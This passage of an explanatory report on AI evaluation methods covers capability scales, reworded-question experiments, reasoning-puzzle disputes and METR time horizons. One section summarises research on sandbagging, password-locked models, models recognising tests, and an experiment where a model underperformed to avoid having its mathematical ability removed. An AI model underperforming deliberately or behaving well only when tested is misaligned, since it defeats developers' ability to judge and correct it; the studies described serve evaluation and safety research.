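where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a = 1, it is 73% for a model one unit above the question's difficulty and 27% for a model one unit below. With a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%.

A computer finds the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. Testers can then compare models that answered different but overlapping sets of questions. They can also spot questions that do little to distinguish the models, such as those that every model gets right.

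The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to whole benchmarks. It can therefore place old and new models on one scale, even though a benchmark hard enough for the new ones would give the old ones scores near zero. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives overall scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking depends on the kind of work, since Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 puts Fable 5.2 at 174 and Astra at 169, three points above Lee's overall score for Astra, so gaps of two or three points deserve little weight.

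A single scale assumes that questions have roughly the same order of difficulty for every model, and Lee's figures show that this is only partly true. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) adds two objections. The estimates change when new models are added to the comparison, and in most versions of the theory a question's difficulty is unknown until some models have tried it, which is too late for someone who needs a prediction about a new task.

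### Predicting success from what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and modelling other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with examples at every level. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ones they settled on.

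A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on the other scales. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and averaged 62% on the questions used to estimate it. Filling the test with copies of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

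The ratings also show that a civil-service exam meant to measure logical reasoning requires several other abilities, so a low score on it does not necessarily mean that a model reasons badly. They show that some tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish between models.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 models. The program takes a question's 18 ratings and an estimate of how easy the answer is to guess, and calculates the probability that the model will succeed. They measured how often the program gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, which would be 50% for pure guessing. It did so 84% of the time for questions from familiar tasks, 81% for tasks left out of the training and 75% for whole benchmarks left out. A language model trained to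 predict success from the question's text also reached 84% on familiar tasks, but only 79% on tasks left out of the training.

People wrote the scales and can understand them, so this is evidence that a good part of the jagged frontier follows demands people can recognise. The predictions are far from certain, though, and they got worse on new benchmarks, mainly for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for those models. The most accurate model they tested was OpenAI's o1, so the shortage would be more serious for the stronger models of 2026.

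### Mapping the facts a model knows

Testers can measure factual knowledge more directly, by asking about each fact separately. Aijaz and colleagues used 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, each with a question in Arabic and one in English. They asked five open models every question eight times. They called a fact known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and otherwise unknown.

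Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Wikipedia is a standard source of training data, so the models had probably been trained on many of these facts but could not reproduce them. The researchers chose Arab culture as a hard case, so the figures do not measure general knowledge.

The models mostly lacked the same facts. For two models from different families, the facts unknown to both made up 75% to 91% of those unknown to either. For known facts, the overlap was only 16% to 61%. Much of this difference arises because unknown facts were so common. The overlap in known facts exceeded chance by more, at 5 to 12 times the expected level. One model's unknown facts still give a useful first estimate of another's. When a fact was unknown to one model, it was unknown to the other 76% to 99% of the time, which is 4 to 22 points better than assuming that every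 fact is unknown.

A single wrong answer is usually enough to identify an unknown fact, since the fact is unknown in 91% to 97% of such cases. Telling known facts from weak ones takes at least four answers. For three of the models, the researchers also trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model just before it answers. The classifier separated known from unknown facts well without the model having to produce any text, but it needs access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their best models. The researchers estimate that starting with the classifier and asking repeatedly only where needed would cut the time for a model with 12 billion parameters from about 39 hours to 3 on a machine with eight graphics processors.

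Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to high made it write about 20 times as much before answering, but the share of known Arabic facts rose only from 11.5% to 16.1%.

A system could use such a map to determine when not to answer. Aijaz and colleagues simulated this with one model in Arabic, letting it answer a question only if an earlier trial answer had been right. Confident wrong answers fell from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%, while right answers fell from 8.5% to 6.9%. This filter needs the correct answer in advance, so it works only for facts that somebody has already checked. The map also contains errors. The scoring program misjudged about 5% to 13% of cases, mostly by rejecting right answers, and when the researchers repeated the test for one model, only 60% of the facts first labeled weak were labeled weak again.

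### What a score supports

A benchmark score is good evidence of how the same version of a model will do on new questions of the same kind in the same setup. Changing the setup can change the score a lot. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles, with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different connection to the model.

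A score is also an average, so it doesn't show which problems a model solves. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on AIME. A high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on another that only looks similar. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 3% on FrontierMath Erdős.

A company that wants to know whether a model can process its invoices may learn more by testing the model on 100 of them, picked at random, than from a published score. If the model gets all 100 right, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar invoices is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 invoices without a mistake.

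## Experiments that change the question, the time or the tools

A benchmark score shows how often a model fails, but not why. To find out why, researchers keep the same version of the model, change one thing about the test, and see whether the failure goes away. They might reword a question, allow a longer answer or let the model run code. If the failure goes away, the thing they changed caused at least part of it. If it stays, they have ruled out one explanation.

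Answers also vary from run to run when nothing changes, so a few new failures prove little. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in their original wording and again in a new wording, and 12 answers go from right to wrong while 2 go from wrong to right. If the wording made no difference, both kinds of change would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The calculation leaves out the 86 questions whose results stayed the same. Experimenters prefer to reuse the same questions because differences in difficulty between questions then cancel out.

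### Reworded questions

An early test of this kind used GSM8K, the set of school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Models generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

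The researchers also added sentences that sound relevant but aren't. In one problem, somebody picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Adding such sentences lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models in the test, lost about 17 points.

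Scores may have fallen when the numbers changed because the models had memorised some of the original problems, or because the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. The kiwi error may have a different cause. Nearly every number matters in school problems, so a model trained on them may learn to use every number it sees. The scores describe models from 2024, but the method doesn't go out of date, since anyone can generate fresh versions of a question.

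### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues combined rewording with repetition, using tasks most people find easy. They started from social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models, then used a trial set of 500 questions to identify 23 narrow skills, such as simple arithmetic and obeying a formatting rule. They wrote new questions for each skill. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

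Each of these "seed" questions had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, be solvable without expertise, and be so simple that a failure by an advanced model would look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. 321 questions met these conditions. The finished exam has 544 prompts covering 20 of the skills, arranged in 136 families of one seed question and three close variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Google keeps 432 of the prompts secret.

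Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without web search or code. A model passed a family of four questions only if it answered all four correctly on each of four attempts. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on single attempts. They passed every family when one success in four attempts was enough, but an average of 85.8% of families when all four attempts had to succeed.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on whole families. Faisal reports a score of 73.7% on whole families for Claude Fable 5.2, although that model is among the strongest on hard benchmarks. The weakest model scored 18.6%. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of models with similar scores is unreliable. The ranking may also depend on how much reasoning each company's settings allow.

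Most of Astra's errors fall in a small number of families. It passed 92.4% of the families, but would have passed only about 70% (0.978^16) if each of its answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right.

The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top five models, even though the exam used only seed questions that at least three of four raters answered correctly. Nobody seems to have asked the raters to answer 16 questions per family without a mistake.

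#### The effect of keeping only questions that a model failed

Kelly and colleagues threw out every question that all five models answered correctly on all four attempts, so the exam's scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions.

Some questions will have passed this filter by luck. If each of the five models has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the chance of at least one error in their 20 total attempts is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Others passed because they exposed a lasting weakness. The five models were older ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the exam may also miss questions that only other companies' models get wrong.

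The filter matters less when comparing success on one attempt with success on every attempt, because both figures come from the same questions. But the size of the gap between them still depends on which questions are in the exam. The gap would probably be smaller for a sample of ordinary requests, most of which a good model answers correctly every time.

#### Errors of perception

Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), so a large share of image errors is expected, but a prompt with an image still produced, on average, at least roughly twice as many errors as a prompt with only text.

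Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with errors on text. This is probably because reasoning lets a model check its arithmetic or notice a rule it forgot, but a model that has misread the picture reasons from the wrong facts.

Tools for inspecting an image might help more. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered 161 questions about scientific images three times each, with code and image tools. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 103 of them (64%) right all three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost the same, 60% and 59%, although Sonnet used tools 3.6 times as often as Sol. But these are different models, and Sonnet might have done worse if it had used tools less. Measuring how much the tools help would require testing the same model with and without them.

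Some errors of perception recur on every attempt. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents questions about photographs and paintings that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each got wrong in the same way on all three attempts. For example, all three models replied that a library shelf had no room for two more books, when the books would have fitted in the gaps. Asking again, taking a majority vote or asking a second model that shares the error cannot correct it. But Elorian chose these examples for display, and some of its answers are debatable. Its answer for where a painted traveller entered the scene was "the bottom edge", but a lenient marker might accept the models' answer, "the lower-left side".

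### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A second way to look for a limit is to make a task longer without changing its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, did this with four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
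- **Checker Jumping.** Two rows of n checkers swap places by sliding and jumping, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The Apple researchers ran each model 25 times at each size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and used a simulator to check every move. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

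On small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, and mostly at three pairs in River Crossing, where the solution takes only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse they also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they were far from their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a sign of a fundamental limit in how such models reason.

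#### Impossible puzzles and long answers

Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. Its clearest objection is that the models got zero for not solving some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the rule that a boat for k people can carry N pairs across only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The boat for three that Shojaee and colleagues used can therefore handle five pairs but not six.

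In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. Their main result for River Crossing still holds, because the puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat is solvable and the models mostly failed it.

Lawsen's other main objection is that the answers to the larger puzzles are too long for the token limit. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit of 64,000, but a list for 13 disks takes about 82,000 and does not. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. An earlier version of Lawsen's calculation assumed that a model rewrites the whole list at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. In the corrected calculation, the final list for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens, so the token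 limit cannot explain failures at that size.

Lawsen replies that models may stop early by choice. In one published output, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That probably accounts for some failures, but the simulator also found illegal moves. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. A transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025) contains the same kind of error. A small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It made more illegal moves and wrote at move 63 that the puzzle was solved, although a solution takes at least 127 moves.

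#### Small errors add up

The score can drop suddenly without a sudden drop in ability. The simulator accepts a solution only if every move is legal, so if each move has the same independent chance p of being right, the chance that all m moves are right is p^m.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
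| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

A model that gets 99% of its moves right would seem to collapse at about eight disks, and one with a tenth as many errors at about eleven or twelve, even though neither model's reasoning stops working at a particular puzzle size.

A constant error rate does not fit all the evidence, because the first error would then come at about the same point on average in any long puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12, so larger puzzles may also have made it worse at each move. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness in picking tokens caused the collapse by turning it off for DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy still collapsed, and slightly earlier in two of the puzzles. That rules out this randomness as the main cause, though a model can still make errors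 at a low rate without it.

#### Writing a program instead

Lawsen then changed the form of the answer by asking for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Several models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas a full list of moves would have taken more than 300,000. Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for this puzzle probably appear in the training data, so a model can recall one without working anything out. They wanted to know whether models can carry out a long procedure by themselves, which Lawsen's experiment doesn't test. It does test whether the model can get the puzzle solved, which is what most users would want to know.

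Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution procedure into the prompt and found that it didn't help. For Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the model has trouble carrying out the steps, because the procedure determines every move. The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker, because the procedure they supplied is a trial-and-error search that leaves the model to explore many dead ends.

#### What a later run found

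*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated two of the puzzles. To get around limits on answer length, it asked for Tower of Hanoi solutions a few moves at a time, and also had two models work on the puzzle together. The models still ran into trouble at about eight disks, so answer length was not the whole explanation. On River Crossing, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs when they were given only solvable ones.

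The second result, success with 100 pairs, doesn't make up for failure with three. By the paper's own rule, 100 pairs need a boat that holds at least four people, which makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. No actor is separated from their agent at any point. Three pairs with a boat for two have no such routine.

Those reasoning models of early 2025 did make errors in long written procedures, well before they reached their output limits. The experiments don't show that later models, or agents that can run code, would make the same errors. They also don't locate a general limit on reasoning, because the same models managed about 100 moves of one puzzle and failed at 11 moves of another. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and they warn against comparing difficulty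 between puzzles by counting moves.

### Answers that run out of room

Testers can often tell directly whether a model gave a wrong answer or no answer. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) recorded how each of 2,550 answers ended and then checked whether it was right. They tested three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, all with their separate reasoning mode switched off, on 150 mathematics problems and 150 multiple-choice science questions.

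With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of Qwen's 450 mathematics answers and 5 of DeepSeek's 300 stopped before reaching a final answer. None of the 750 science answers did. Ordinary scoring would count all 54 as errors. Qwen's 49 make up 11% of its mathematics answers, so its mathematics score could in principle rise by as much as 11 points with a higher limit.

A higher token limit doesn't guarantee a right answer, though. When Yang and Hou raised DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens, all five unfinished cases reached an answer, three of them right and two wrong. Nobody could have told these cases apart without the second run.

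The marking affected the results even more than the limit did. An automatic marker put DeepSeek about 8 points behind Qwen on the mathematics problems. Yang and Hou then had three other language models recheck answers that the marker might have wrongly rejected, and DeepSeek came out about 7 points ahead. But the recheck covered 70 DeepSeek answers and only 24 from Qwen, so DeepSeek had more chances to gain. The reversal is therefore evidence that rechecking only some of the failures can change which model wins, but not that DeepSeek is better at mathematics.

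### Hidden abilities and how to recover them

Giving a model more room to answer and marking its answers better are simple forms of elicitation. Even when better prompts and further training don't help, testers can't be sure the model lacks the ability, because nobody knows in advance what it can do.

Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform at full strength when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then tried several methods of reaching that score without the password and measured how much of the ability each one recovered.

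Further training on a few high-quality examples often recovered all of the locked ability. Training on one locked task also tended to unlock others, even those with a different password. When the researchers had no good examples and could only mark the model's own attempts, training it to earn better marks still often worked, but less reliably. This situation matters for advanced models because no person can write good examples of a task that only the model can do.

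In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models whose hidden ability is harder to recover. Well-chosen prompts still brought out the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only further training did so on programming tasks. A tester who had tried only prompts would have concluded that the model couldn't program.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had one team train some models to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too.

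That last finding complicates every experiment of this kind, because training can teach a new ability as well as reveal an old one. The number of examples needed can help distinguish the two. If a model that wrote no working programs writes many after seeing five examples, it probably knew how to program already, since five programs can't teach the whole skill. If it needs 50,000, it may have learned the skill from them. Testers can also give the same training to a model known to lack the ability and see how far it gets.

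Researchers created all these artificial locks with a little training, so a little training may remove them more easily than it would remove whatever keeps an ordinary model from using what it has learned. Working on locked models is therefore only a minimum requirement for an elicitation method. A method that fails on them should not be trusted when it finds no hidden abilities in a new model.

### When a model recognises a test

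Test results also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would assign the test the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the people in the study. Tests were easier to recognize in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats.

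Recognising a test lowers a model's score only if the model also has a reason to do badly. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) supplied such a reason in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. They gave models a goal that depended on mathematics, then a set of multiplication problems. In one version, a document the models could read explained that high scores would lead the developers to remove their mathematical ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the problems right when high scores had no such consequence and 34% when they did.

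The experimenters built the motive into the scenario, so the result doesn't show how often models underperform in ordinary tests. A customer who tests a model on invoices has little reason to worry about deliberate underperformance. It is a more serious problem in tests of dangerous abilities, where a company may rely on a low score to decide whether to release a model, and in tests of conduct, where a model that detects that it is being tested may behave well only until the test ends.

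### A checklist for telling a model's limit from a fault in the test

Before concluding that a model can't do a task, a tester can work through these steps, which go roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. **Solve the task.** A person or a program should complete it under the same rules and with the same information. This would have caught the impossible river crossings.
2. **Read the failures.** Sort them into wrong answers, unfinished answers, refusals, and right answers that the marker rejected. Recheck the same share of answers for every model, including some that the marker accepted.
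3. **Repeat the question unchanged.** If a model fails ten times out of ten, its success rate is probably below about 26%. If it succeeds once, the problem is at least partly one of reliability.
4. **Vary the question.** Change names, numbers, layout and wording, but keep the difficulty the same. Failure on one version alone suggests trouble with the wording. Success on the published version alone suggests memorisation.
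5. **Find the first mistake.** In a long task, an error at step 40 of 255 calls for a different remedy from an answer that stops, correct so far, at step 200. Try shorter versions to see whether accuracy declines gradually.
6. **Add room, then tools.** Change them separately. If a code runner fixes the failure, the limit applies to the model working alone, and customers who have the tool may never meet it.
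7. **Try harder to bring the ability out.** Use prompts by someone who knows the model well and, if the developer allows it, further training on a few good examples. First try the same methods on a model with an ability that somebody has hidden.
8. **Make the test look like real work.** Remove signs such as placeholder names and neat multiple-choice options, and compare the results with a sample of real use where privacy rules allow.
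9. **Report the conditions with the failure.** "No success in ten attempts with this prompt, 8,000 tokens and no tools" is a finding that someone else can check and perhaps overturn.

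## Tests built from long tasks and real work

Most benchmark questions take a person minutes, but paid work usually involves longer tasks. An agent that does well on short questions may still fail a programming job that takes a person a day, because an early mistake can affect everything it builds afterwards. Testers give agents tasks that take skilled people hours or days, or work that an organisation's own staff would otherwise do, to find out where the agents start to fail.

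### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. **Collect tasks.** Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. Each must be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.
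2. **Time skilled people.** METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task's length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
3. **Run the agent.** The agent tries each task about six times, within a limit on tokens and time, and each attempt passes or fails.
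4. **Fit a curve.** A computer finds the curve that best describes how the success rate falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. On this scale, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from eight to sixteen.
5. **Read off the horizons.** These are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is logistic:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula of item response theory, with the logarithm of the horizon as the agent's ability and the logarithm of the human time as the task's difficulty. The success rate is 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

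Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Its success on other tasks depends on the slope:

| Human time | Success rate if β = 1 | Success rate if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 33% |

The 80% horizon is 4 hours with the steeper curve and 1 hour with the shallower one. METR gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of somewhat over an hour, which implies a slope of roughly 0.6. With that slope, the invented agent's 80% horizon would be about 95 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

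The slope matters even more at higher success rates. The same agent's 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes if β is 1 and about 6 seconds if β is 0.5. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the results.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR times people who are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

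A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length often succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern in METR's data on 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts had been independent and had followed the fitted curve. The time a task takes humans therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular agent.

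### How fast horizons have grown

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, it found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 of the models. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

The new tasks lowered the estimates for some older models and raised those for newer ones. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. This made recent growth look faster:

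| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. The starting date affects the doubling time more than the new tasks do. A trend that starts in 2024 is fitted to fewer models, so the shortest doubling time is the least certain.

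*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. This is faster than the original seven-month trend, but it falls between the January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it doesn't by itself show that growth sped up during 2026.

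### Running out of hard tasks

An agent's horizon becomes harder to measure as it approaches the length of the longest tasks in the set. None of the 228 tasks is longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

Opus 4.6 reached this region in February 2026, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). At one doubling every 131 days, the ends of that interval are about 16 months of progress apart. The interval is so wide because the horizon estimate depends on the tasks an agent fails, and few such tasks were left.

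A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR recalculated horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one task that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed. Training on the public tasks could explain such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

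In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month later it published results from its tests of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not yet released at the time of testing. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not get an upper bound from the tasks.

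A test shows the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails enough of it. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. The tasks also gave some direct evidence of weakness, because the model occasionally misread subtle instructions. In a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. These faults make METR's judgement plausible, but they are much weaker evidence than failures on a set of weeks-long projects would be.

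*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. If agents' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 8 hours to 32 in about seven months, so the new tasks might not stay hard for long.

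### Tasks that require judgement

Kinniment and colleagues' update added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

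One possible reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which works well when a program can check them, as it can with code and much of mathematics. A good choice of research direction is harder to reward, because people may disagree about it and may take months to learn whether it succeeded. If this explanation is right, horizons measured on automatically checked tasks will overstate what models can do on tasks that no program can check.

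Two tasks can't establish that models lack judgement in general, though. "Useful" is also a demanding standard. A researcher may reject a competent design because it resembles an existing test, and many designs by people would probably fail too. To tell whether models are worse than people at producing useful designs, METR would need to mix in designs by people and hide who wrote each one.

### What the criticisms change

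Time horizons are based on the assumption that the time a task takes a human is a good measure of how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it, without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

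Their curves predicted results on task families left out of the fitting better than the straight-line version did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into time, and rescaled them to match METR's chart, the points fell almost exactly where METR's had. But they see no reason why the straight-line relation should continue beyond 30 hours. Longer tasks could be unusually easy or hard for their length, and a horizon of several weeks would then mean something different from what the chart suggests today.

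The shape of the success curve matters most for the strongest models. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve may cross 50% at a longer task length. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon more sensibly rose, nearly doubling to over two hours.

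Human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose recorded times are too high, because an error that raises a task's time also makes it more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the horizons of the best models.

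People's failed attempts have the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful times, so if slower people tend to give up, the average is too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to account for the failures, and also carries the uncertainty in every human time through to the final result. The table compares the sizes of these effects.

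| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A different selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
| Another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
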